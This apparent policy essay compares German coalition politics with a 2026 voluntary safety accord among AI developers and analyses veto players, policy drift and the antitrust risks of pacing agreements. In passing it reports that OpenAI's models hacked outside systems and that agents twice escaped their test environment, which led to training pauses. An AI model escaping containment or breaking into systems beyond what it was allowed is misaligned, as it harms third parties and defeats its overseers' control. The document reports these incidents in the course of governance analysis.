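David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. A few days earlier, on the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu noted. The internal teams that the accord requires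 will help only if executives take their warnings more seriously.

Staff who leave can describe what they saw, but they lose access to anything newer and can't publish confidential documents. Until 2024, OpenAI also threatened in its exit papers to take away shares that departing employees had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the threat only after journalists published it.

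Outside critics depend even more on what the companies release. The political scientist Dave Karpf accepted Amodei's argument that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was very concerned about the danger, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. Even Mowshowitz (2026), who takes the danger very seriously, objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

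These arguments are about motives and published plans. None of the critics could demand documents from Anthropic, whereas a quarter of the Bundestag's members can demand them from a ministry. State attorneys general in the United States do have that power over AI developers. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Their cases are about harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children, so any documents they obtain may contain little about how fast OpenAI is developing its next model.

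Congress has wider powers, but a committee's majority or chair normally decides whether to issue subpoenas, and a minority has no general right like the German one. The Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expected hearings and subpoenas. AI companies will then face something like a committee of inquiry for the first time since they signed the accord. This scrutiny depends on one party having won an election, and a later majority could drop it.

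### Why partners who disagree leave rules alone

A weak opposition would matter less if the partners kept improving policy. The political scientist George Tsebelis explained in *Veto Players* (2002) why they often can't. A *veto player* is anybody whose consent is needed to change a policy. Each veto player has a preferred policy and accepts only changes that bring the current policy closer to it.

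Suppose a safety rule can have any strictness from 0 to 10, and two partners must agree on changes. One wants the rule at 4 and the other wants it at 8. If the present rule is at 1, the lenient partner will accept any increase up to 7, which is as far from 4 as 1 is. The strict partner is seven points from what it wants and will accept any increase. Both will therefore accept any new rule between 1 and 7.

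| Present rule | Partner at 4 accepts | Partner at 8 accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 7 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 7 |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 10 | 3 to 5 |
| 5 | 3 to 5 | 5 to 10 | no change |
| 7 | 1 to 7 | 7 to 9 | no change |
| 10 | 0 to 10 | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |

If the current rule is at 5, the lenient partner wants to loosen it and the strict partner wants to tighten it, so the rule stays. The same is true of any rule between 4 and 8. The partners can make one large reform when they start from a bad rule, but that reform usually moves the rule into the range where they can't agree on another.

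Adding partners can make rules harder to change. If a third veto player prefers a rule at 2, no rule between 2 and 8 can change. From a rule at 1, all three will accept an increase only as far as 3, because the third player would rather keep 1 than go further. But a partner whose preference lies between 2 and 8 adds no obstacle, because it will accept any change that the partners at both ends accept. Tsebelis called this absorption.

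He tested the idea on laws about working time and working conditions in West European countries from 1981 to 1991. Governments whose parties were further apart passed fewer important laws. This result is consistent with his idea, though it covers only one field of policy over one decade.

### When the rule stays and the risk grows

A rule can weaken while its text stays the same, which political scientists call *policy drift*. Jacob Hacker brought this idea into the study of welfare states in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004). The American federal minimum wage, for example, has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, but it now buys about a third less because prices have risen.

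AI safety rules are very exposed to drift. A test that caught dangerous abilities in one year's models may miss them in the next year's. Suppose the scale measures how much protection a rule gives against current risks, and a rule at 5 slips to 4 because models have improved. The lenient partner now has the level of protection it wanted without a vote, so it has no reason to repair the rule. Both partners want to strengthen the rule only once it slips below 4, and even then they can agree only on a small increase, such as from 3.5 to at most 4.5.

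If the strict partner waits until the rule has fallen to 1, it can ask for as much as 7. A government may sometimes wait like that over pensions, but a developer that waited would run the risk it wanted to reduce.

A better way out of the deadlock is for the lenient partner to change its mind. If growing danger moves that partner's preference from 4 to 7, the deadlock at 5 ends immediately and both partners accept anything up to 9. The Hugging Face break-in mattered so much in the autumn of 2026 partly because it could change what people wanted as well as what they knew.

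### What the grand coalitions changed

German grand coalitions have passed major reforms, which seems to contradict Tsebelis's argument. The first rewrote the financial relations between the federal government and the states in 1969. The second raised the retirement age to 67 and in 2009 put the debt brake into the constitution.

The debt brake limits federal borrowing in normal times to 0.35% of economic output. The previous rule allowed borrowing up to the amount of public investment, with generous exceptions, and the debt had grown under it for decades. The CDU/CSU and the leading Social Democrats both thought the old rule too loose, so they were like two partners facing a rule at 1. In the Bundestag, 418 members voted for the change, about ten more than the required two thirds.

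Constitutional changes need a two-thirds majority in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states. In 2009 nobody could reach that without both large blocs. The SPD could therefore have blocked the debt brake even in opposition, so governing with it added no obstacle. Ordinary laws need only a simple majority in the Bundestag, and a smaller coalition of like-minded parties can pass them more easily than a grand coalition can.

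After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Germany needed far more money for defence, and it had neglected public investment for years. The borrowing limit now prevented more spending than the grand coalition that wrote it had intended, and Scholz's coalition fell apart over the consequences. In March 2025, after the election but before the new Bundestag met, the CDU/CSU, SPD and Greens used the outgoing parliament to exempt most defence spending from the limit and create a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate protection. They hurried because the AfD and the Left would hold more than a third of the new seats. Today the coalition and the Greens together have 413 seats, seven short of the two thirds needed to amend the limit again.

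Some agreements don't fit on a single scale. In 2005 the CDU/CSU campaigned for raising value-added tax from 16% to 18% and the SPD campaigned against any increase, but together they raised it to 19%. The model would have predicted a rate between 16% and 18%. The parties were also negotiating over the deficit and spending, and the extra revenue made those disputes easier to settle. In 2014 the partners put two expensive wishes into one law, early retirement on a full pension for the SPD and higher pensions for mothers for the CDU/CSU. Partners can often agree by trading concessions like these when other people pay for them.

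The coalition was fighting about that early retirement in late November 2026. If the partners can't agree, the 2014 law stays in force, which suits the SPD better than the CDU/CSU. The law's cost depends on how many people reach retirement age, so it can grow without a vote.

An agreement between party leaders can also fail in parliament. In July 2025 the coalition had to postpone the election of new judges to the Constitutional Court because too many CDU/CSU members of parliament refused to support an SPD candidate whom their own leaders had accepted. She withdrew, and the Bundestag elected another SPD nominee in September.

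The AfD gains from such failures and has said so in private. In 2025 its parliamentary group wrote a strategy paper about driving apart the CDU/CSU and the parties to its left. Heising (2026) argued in *Flächenbrand nicht mit Benzin löschen* that the strategy paper should have been a warning to the centrist parties, and that the coalition was splitting instead.

German coalitions have also found a way to counter drift. When the third grand coalition introduced a national minimum wage of €8.50 in 2015, it set up a commission of employers and trade unions to propose a new rate every two years. The governing parties therefore don't have to negotiate a new rate each time prices rise. They can still intervene, as Scholz's government did when it raised the wage to €12 in 2022.

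### From Amodei's plan to the accord

AI developers had their own quick negotiation in September 2026. Amodei published his plan on the 12th and signed the White House Accord 17 days later. The wording in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) allows a comparison.

| Matter | Amodei's plan, 12 September | Accord, 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessors | a team with continuing, employee-like access | an independent auditor or evaluator, with no stated level of access |
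| What they examine | safety commitments, incidents, models and the way companies train them | whether the company's controls work as intended |
| Common standards | agreed among developers in democratic countries | regular meetings of the signatories |
| Pace | limits on the rate of unchecked progress | nothing |
| Role of government | require evaluators and support coordination | laws "may make sense" over time |
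| Authoritarian countries | agreements, as far as anyone can verify them | nothing |

The accord kept outside assessment in a weaker form and dropped the limit on pace. It apparently lets companies choose their own evaluators and keep the findings to themselves, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). But it went beyond the plan's three steps by adding a board committee that receives all the reports. It also brought in Meta and xAI, which had not offered to admit embedded evaluators.

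This is roughly what the veto-player model predicts for a large group that starts from a low level. All six companies had to accept the text, so it could go no further than the least willing company would allow. But it isn't clear which company that was. Trent reported that Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all agreed with Amodei within hours of his essay. If they meant it, three of the four main rivals wanted to slow down, and a limit on pace should have had a chance of being accepted.

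There are two likely explanations. One is that the companies gave up nothing by agreeing, because Amodei had asked each of them to slow down only as part of a coordinated effort. The other is that the president was also a veto player, and probably the most lenient one. On the morning of the signing, Trump vowed not to "stifle" the technology, according to Basu. Competition law was another obstacle to any agreement on pace, and 17 days was not long to resolve it. Nobody has published drafts of the accord, so outsiders can't tell which signatory objected to what.

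Amodei signed a weak agreement but still publicly asked for a stronger one. He was polite about the accord at the White House, where he said that "we can win safely" if everyone worked together, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). In November he wrote that it "advocated similar steps" to his embedded evaluators, which gives it too much credit, but in the same essay he proposed a law with speed limits.

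The accord's only provision against drift is regular meetings. But the same companies, with the same disagreements, have to approve each update to the standards. Following the example of the German minimum wage, the signatories could improve on this by letting an independent body such as METR revise the tests on a fixed schedule, and keep their own negotiations for larger questions.

### Promises that depend on rivals

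Several developers had already written into their safety frameworks what they would do if others did not adopt similar safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of the same year made the company's adoption of its protocols depend partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

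Anthropic had a comparable clause in the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that this would add little to the total risk. It promised to say so openly and to press the US government for regulation. Anthropic went further in the third version, published in February 2026, promising to match or exceed its competitors' safety measures but to delay development only if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

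There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If anybody can already download a model that helps with a certain kind of cyberattack, Anthropic prevents few attacks by refusing the same help. The clauses also resemble the strategy that sustains cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player cooperates as long as the other does. A rival has one more reason to keep its safeguards if it knows that loosening them will lead OpenAI to do the same.

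In the repeated game the condition applies to the partner, but in these frameworks it can apply to any developer at the frontier, including one that never joined a pact and doesn't care whether the others loosen their rules. Suppose three developers have safeguards at 8, 6 and 4, and each may go down to one point above the least careful developer. If an outsider then releases a comparable model with safeguards at 1, all three may go down to 2 without breaking a promise. They lose that permission if the outsider later improves, but any model weights already released remain public.

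Each company also decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, though it has a commercial reason to think they aren't and can't see most of the evidence. Evaluators who worked inside several companies could settle that question as well. The promises companies made in Seoul contained no exception for what rivals do.

A German coalition partner needs the other partner's votes to loosen a law as well as to tighten one. Developers need each other's agreement to raise a common standard, but the clauses let any of them lower its own framework alone, a difference from coalition government that the scale from 0 to 10 does not capture. Deadlock among the six signatories would therefore hold back improvements without protecting existing safeguards.

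## What competition law allows developers to agree

When the CDU/CSU and the SPD negotiate a coalition, they can share out the ministries, promise to vote together and refuse to work with the AfD without anyone's permission, and no court will ask whether this reduces competition for votes. Companies that made a similar bargain would risk a lawsuit from any of their customers. Four AI subscribers brought such a lawsuit in September 2026, six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing.

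### Two ways of judging an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would outlaw most business contracts. A baker who promises all her bread to one café, for example, can't sell it to another. In 1911 the Supreme Court therefore limited the law to unreasonable restraints, and American courts now have two ways of deciding what is unreasonable.

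Some agreements between competitors are illegal *per se* (in themselves). The plaintiff only has to prove that the competitors made the agreement, and the court won't consider their reasons for it. Price-fixing is the usual example, along with dividing up customers and limiting output. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff first shows that the agreement harms competition, and the defendants then try to show that it also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Such cases can take years, and defendants usually win them.

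Felstead (2026) pointed out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that rivals who pause together are in effect promising each other to hold back their products. A court that saw a pause agreement as a limit on output would condemn it without asking about safety. Felstead quoted the US Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that such limits are ordinarily illegal per se.

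That case also gives developers a little hope. The NCAA, which runs American college sport, had limited how many football games its members could sell to television. The Court still applied the rule of reason, because sports teams can't play each other without agreeing on some things. It then struck the limit down. Developers would struggle to make the same argument, because OpenAI can produce ChatGPT without agreeing on anything with Anthropic.

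### Why safety is a weak defence

Even under the rule of reason, developers would have to explain how slowing down helps competition. The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public with badly designed bridges and buildings.

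Without deciding whether that was true, the Supreme Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. It called the society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The judges also rejected an exception for dangerous products, which they thought would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". In 2021, in a case about benefits for college athletes, the Court again refused to exempt a restraint with an important social aim.

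The main argument for pacing is very close to the one the engineers lost. The developers say competition drives each of them to move faster than is safe, so they should agree to compete less.

Developers could make the narrower argument that a common safety test benefits competition. If hospitals hesitate to buy AI systems because they can't tell which ones are safe, a common test would help them compare products and might bring more buyers into the market. This argument works for agreements on testing and disclosure, but hardly for a limit on the speed of development.

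Felstead thought a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins when a model fails a test, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the developers. That difference is real but one of degree, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who didn't hire the engineer. A company's lawyers would be unwise to rely on a court being more lenient for this reason.

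### When a standard excludes a competitor

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) is about a safety standard that kept out a new product. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 the code allowed steel but not plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed adding it to the code, and one of the association's expert panels agreed.

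Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, then worked with other steel interests to recruit 230 people to join the association and vote against the change at its annual meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head sued, and the jury awarded it $3.8 million in damages, which were tripled under antitrust law.

The jury also found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe, but the company was still held liable. A sincere concern about safety therefore does not protect developers who manipulate the standard-writing process.

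Allied had argued that it was in effect lobbying the governments that adopt the code. American companies may lobby together for laws that hurt their rivals, under a doctrine from a 1961 railway case. The Supreme Court refused to extend this protection to votes in a private association whose members had a financial interest in the result. It said that a product standard is "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products". Courts tolerate such agreements when experts decide on the merits and the procedure keeps interested companies from biasing the result.

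The regular meetings of the White House Accord companies don't obviously satisfy that condition. Indian Head could at least propose a change and vote on it, but a newcomer has no seat at the six companies' meetings.

A standards body can also be liable. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a vice-president of the leading maker of a boiler safety device also sat on the committee that interpreted the society's safety code. He helped draft an enquiry about a newcomer's device, and the society's reply implied that the device was unsafe. His company's salesmen showed the reply to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable even though it had gained nothing. An organisation such as the Frontier Model Forum would need to watch what its members' employees do in its name.

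### Possible agreements, from safest to riskiest

These cases support a rough ranking of the agreements developers might make, based on how American courts would probably react. The ranking is a judgement, because no American court has yet ruled on a safety pact between AI developers.

| Agreement | Probable treatment | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing reports of safety incidents | rule of reason | low |
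| Using common tests | rule of reason | low, if outsiders can use the tests on equal terms |
| Releasing a model only if it meets agreed conditions | rule of reason, or per se if the conditions mainly limit output | medium to high |
| Limiting the pace of development | quite possibly per se | high |
| Refusing to deal with non-members | per se if members control something rivals need | high |

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce US antitrust law, said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to cause antitrust problems. The same reasoning should cover an incident report, such as one saying that a model escaped its test environment. The antitrust risk rises if the report also includes the next model's release date or price.

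Developers can agree on a common safety test as long as each decides for itself what to do about the result. They risk breaking competition law if they design the test around their own products or charge newcomers more to take it.

*Release conditions.* Felstead discussed a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the others stop work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

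- If each company decides for itself whether to stop, under public pressure, there is no agreement and very little risk.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still reduces another company's output, so a court might treat the contracts as a single agreement.
- If the companies promise each other to stop, they risk per se treatment.

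A promise to stop when a model fails a test responds to a specific danger. A general limit on the rate of progress looks more like an ordinary limit on output, because it applies even when nobody has found such a danger.

A single company may normally choose its customers, but rivals who jointly refuse to deal with someone may be organising an illegal boycott. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that gas companies refused to supply gas for burners without a gas association's seal of approval, and that its competitors had influenced the tests for that seal. The Supreme Court held that the arrangement was illegal if the allegations were true. An agreement by cloud companies to rent chips only to developers that had passed a members' test would be very similar.

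A joint blacklist of companies that distil other developers' models would also be risky. In 1941 the US Supreme Court ruled against the Fashion Originators' Guild, whose members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their dresses. The designers argued that copying was itself wrongful, but the Court held that this didn't entitle them to organise a boycott. Anthropic can block a suspected copier from Claude on its own, but if it agreed with OpenAI and Google that all three would block the company, it would need a better legal argument than the designers had. The German parties' firewall would also be a clear case of a boycott under this standard if the parties were companies.

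Felstead pointed out that a pause works only if the companies commit themselves, notify each other, verify compliance and punish anyone who breaks the agreement. Each of these steps also helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A vague pact that nobody can enforce is therefore the safest legally, but it lacks the monitoring that would make it stable.

### The European rule

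Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. But the article exempts agreements that bring progress and pass a fair share of the benefit to consumers, if the restriction is indispensable and leaves enough competition.

Two decisions show how the European Commission has applied these rules. In 1999 it approved an agreement among washing-machine manufacturers to stop making and importing their least efficient models, because households and the environment would both benefit. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported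 the cartel.

The washing-machine makers set a minimum standard and could still compete to exceed it, while the carmakers limited how far they would improve. An agreement between AI developers on minimum safety testing resembles the washing-machine agreement, and one limiting capabilities resembles the carmakers' agreement. But the carmakers held back the cleaner technology, whereas the AI developers would be holding back the more dangerous one. That should count in the developers' favour, though they would still have to prove that no less restrictive agreement would be enough.

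### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name of Musk's AI company) in the federal court for Northern California. The plaintiffs use AI in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying US subscribers.

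The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. They argue that an agreement that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce" harms consumers (quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They want triple damages, a court order against the agreement, and a jury trial.

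Antitrust plaintiffs often depend on leaked emails or a confessing cartel member. Stan (2026) noted in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that this complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". According to the complaint, Amodei made the offer in his essay of 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis accepted it the same day by publicly agreeing with him.

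According to *Chatbot subscribers accuse AI giants of antitrust law breach* (So, 2026), the plaintiffs complain that the companies took a "shortcut" by substituting "collective restraint for individual accountability". They support any company's own decision to slow down for safety, and don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Nor do they claim that the companies invented the danger. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could kill everybody if private agreements between profit-seeking companies are allowed to control its safety.

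In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the US Supreme Court found an illegal agreement among eight film distributors without proof that they had discussed it with each other. A cinema chain had sent all eight the same letter, which named every recipient and demanded restrictions on cheaper cinemas, and the distributors largely complied. The Court held that it was enough that each distributor knew the plan required joint action and took part in it.

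But the distributors actually imposed the restrictions. Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with an essay that set no speed limit, and the accord all four companies signed soon afterwards doesn't set one either. A judge could conclude that they have so far agreed only that slowing down would be a good idea.

Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to state facts that make an agreement plausible before they can demand internal documents. Alleging only that companies behaved alike doesn't meet that test.

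The plaintiffs would also have to show a loss. If a pact made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5% less, each subscriber would lose $12 a year, and ten million subscribers would lose $120 million, or $360 million after tripling. These numbers are invented, and measuring the real loss would require estimating how good Claude would have been without the pact. The companies can afford that sum, but in antitrust cases each defendant can be liable for the whole amount, including losses suffered by its rivals' customers.

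The reports on the case date from its first days, before any judge had ruled. Defendants in such cases usually start by asking the court to dismiss the case, and a ruling on that request would be the first real indication of how courts see pacing.

### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem in his September essay, where he wrote that it would help if the government mediated between the developers or at least enabled them to talk. Officials wouldn't have to take part, but they would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". An *antitrust waiver* is official permission for competitors to agree on something that competition law might otherwise forbid.

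OpenAI was less cautious. Two days after the essay, Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the company did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Stan, the complaint in *Buist* cites Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead as proof of intent.

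The first inference is unfair to Amodei, since a company that asks the government for permission has behaved better than one that says nothing. Lehane's statement may be more damaging, because it suggests that the companies were talking before the public exchange the plaintiffs rely on, and the plaintiffs can ask for records of those talks if the case proceeds.

Before the problem became public, some senators had tried to solve it by securing a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The exemption had not become law by the time of the lawsuit, so the plaintiffs could still state that Congress had enacted none.

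Other politicians were hostile. Republican senator Josh Hawley said that "there is no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate outside antitrust law (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies were sincere in asking for more safety regulation while also seeking exemptions that would let them agree on limits to development (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

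The two requests can be consistent, since a company might want permission to coordinate now because it expects regulation to take years. But Ferguson had some reason for suspicion, because a company that obtained both could help write the rules and also agree with its rivals on how hard to compete under them.

The Trump administration called the developers' proposal "moat-digging", after the business term for a company's protection from competitors. David Sacks replied that the companies were free to slow down alone. He was right about the law, because section 1 applies only to agreements. OpenAI had paused parts of its development on its own after the Hugging Face break-in, and in late September it paused training again when its agents escaped a second time, as Fortune reported.

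Those were short responses to particular accidents, and Sacks's answer doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma. Felstead recalled that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked every laboratory in an open letter to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Each could legally have paused, but none could be confident that the others would follow.

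The White House Accord did not give developers an antitrust waiver. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval gave the companies no immunity, because Congress had specified how to obtain it. Trump's signature may make a federal lawsuit unlikely while he is in office, but it doesn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. The accord is probably fairly safe anyway, because it doesn't limit output.

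### How to make coordination lawful

The least ambitious remedy is a *business review letter*. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions. This requires no new law, and officials can attach conditions, such as open membership or a ban on discussing release dates. But a letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented *Buist*.

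General guidelines have the same limit, though courts may find them persuasive. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. They have since opened a joint inquiry into new ones, and several submissions asked them to protect work on AI safety, according to Felstead. He wanted the guidelines to explain when a court should judge a pause under the rule of reason.

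Antitrust experts seem to prefer this modest approach. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel how the law should treat rivals who agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The most common answer was that the companies need no exemption but that guidance would help. One expert asked for prompt replies to requests for review letters, and warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another objected even to a review of safety benefits, because the engineers' case arguably prevents officials from weighing safety against competition.

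The Chamber, a business lobby, published the answers anonymously and gave no numbers, so they are weak evidence of what the profession thinks. A single question also covered very different agreements. An expert who believes existing law can handle "legitimate cooperation" may have been thinking of shared tests, which the law already treats fairly generously. The panel's preferred remedy, a review letter, would do much less for a speed limit on development, because it would leave the agreement open to private lawsuits.

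Government-supervised talks could offer more protection. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government bring competitors together to make voluntary agreements for national defence, under rules that the attorney general helps to set. Companies that follow such an agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Somebody would have to argue that pacing AI counts as national defence, and the president would have to want the talks. That is doubtful, because Trump said in September that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

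Hanley and Rao dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as a ruse, but their essay is about how to structure safety talks until Washington has what they consider real leadership. Their position is compatible with the legal ranking above, since developers can discuss a good deal about safety without agreeing to limit anything.

Congress could also pass a narrow exemption, as it did in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which allowed companies to exchange information about cyber threats but expressly kept the bans on price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts. A similar law for AI could permit agreements on testing and on pauses after a failed test, require the companies to admit any developer that meets the same conditions, and expire after two or three years. Such a law would give newcomers some protection that an informal pact lacks. But the more an exemption permits,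 the harder it is to tell whether a pause serves safety or the leaders' finances.

Almost none of the Chamber's experts wanted Congress to write an exemption. One feared that technology would soon make an exemption obsolete, a serious objection in a field that changes within months. Guidance is easier to revise than a statute, but also easier for the next administration to withdraw.

The last option is to replace the agreement with regulation. If a statute required every developer to stop when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, companies that stopped would be obeying the law, and Felstead thought the antitrust problem would largely disappear. One of the Chamber's experts also preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they don't have the right incentives.

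Felstead called this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. By mid-September, the window for Congress to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The Democratic majorities that take office in January 2027 make a bill more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

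Regulation also poses a risk to newcomers. The four defendants in *Buist* may be unable to agree on a speed limit, but they can lawfully join in asking Congress for one that also binds their smaller competitors. If Congress set the thresholds to suit them, a newcomer could not use the Sherman Act against the companies that lobbied for those thresholds.

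## Where the comparison fails because developers are not elected

Basu reported that Trump compared the White House Accord to "a constitution". Under Germany's constitution, a grand coalition governs because voters elected its members, and only until the next election. Parliament can replace the chancellor, and a court can strike down the coalition's laws. The companies that signed the accord face no such limits on what they agree, though they do have to consider shareholders, customers and governments.

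### What holds each of them to account

Even Merz's mandate is indirect, because Germans vote for parties, not coalitions. The two blocs won 44.9% of the vote in 2025 on a turnout of 82.5%, so about 37% of eligible voters backed them. SPD members then approved the coalition agreement, with about 85% voting in favour. Trump was the only elected politician to sign the accord, and Congress did not vote on it.

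How much it matters that developers are unelected depends on what they agree to do. They need no mandate to slow their own work or test their own models, just as the FDP needed none to walk out of coalition talks in 2017. They do need one to restrict what other people may build or buy, for example by keeping other companies' models off the market.

A coalition agreement ends, at the latest, when a new Bundestag meets, and any bills not yet passed lapse. The accord's reported terms include no end date. That makes it easier to keep, but outsiders have no date when they can expect a new bargain.

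The Bundestag replaced a chancellor in 1982, when the FDP changed sides and helped elect Helmut Kohl. Shareholders can in principle remove a chief executive too, but their votes depend on their shares. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't remove him. In 2023 Anthropic created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and could eventually choose most of its directors. The trust limits the investors' power, but the public doesn't choose the trustees either.

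Investors don't always oppose caution. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have liked something else in the announcement.

Customers can react faster than voters because they can cancel a subscription without waiting for an election, but they need another supplier. If all the leading developers follow the same rules, a dissatisfied customer has to go to an outsider, much as Germans who are tired of both large blocs vote for smaller parties. A pact that shuts out newcomers therefore weakens one of the few checks on it. People who buy nothing from the developers have no such influence, although a disaster could harm them just as much.

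A new developer can also sue under competition law, but it usually has to show harm to competition in the whole market, and unfair treatment of one company may not be enough. In Germany, the Federal Constitutional Court can annul a coalition's law for treating parties unequally, as it did in 1968 with the threshold for campaign money.

A pact binds only its members, so it is less effective than a law but also less oppressive. DeepSeek, for example, currently loses nothing by ignoring the accord. Amodei wrote, in a passage that Lawfare quoted, that AI's risks require both voluntary steps and government actions "that bind everyone". Once a legislature turns the members' rules into law, outsiders have to obey rules that their competitors drafted. A vote in parliament would give those rules a mandate, but a weak one if the legislators merely copied the companies' text.

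### What an outsider keeps

The AfD has lost little besides the chance to govern. Its 152 members of the Bundestag can speak and vote, it receives some state funding, and it can campaign on its exclusion. Other parties have refused to let it chair parliamentary committees, a refusal the Constitutional Court allowed in 2024. The party leads the polls after more than thirteen years of exclusion.

Unlike an opposition party, a company outside a safety pact has no seats that keep it in place until the next election. Suppose a newcomer has $120 million in cash, takes in $10 million a month and spends $15 million. It can continue for two years. If hospitals and banks decide to buy only from members of the pact and its revenue halves, its money runs out in one year. If the large cloud companies also refuse to rent it chips, it may be unable to train another model.

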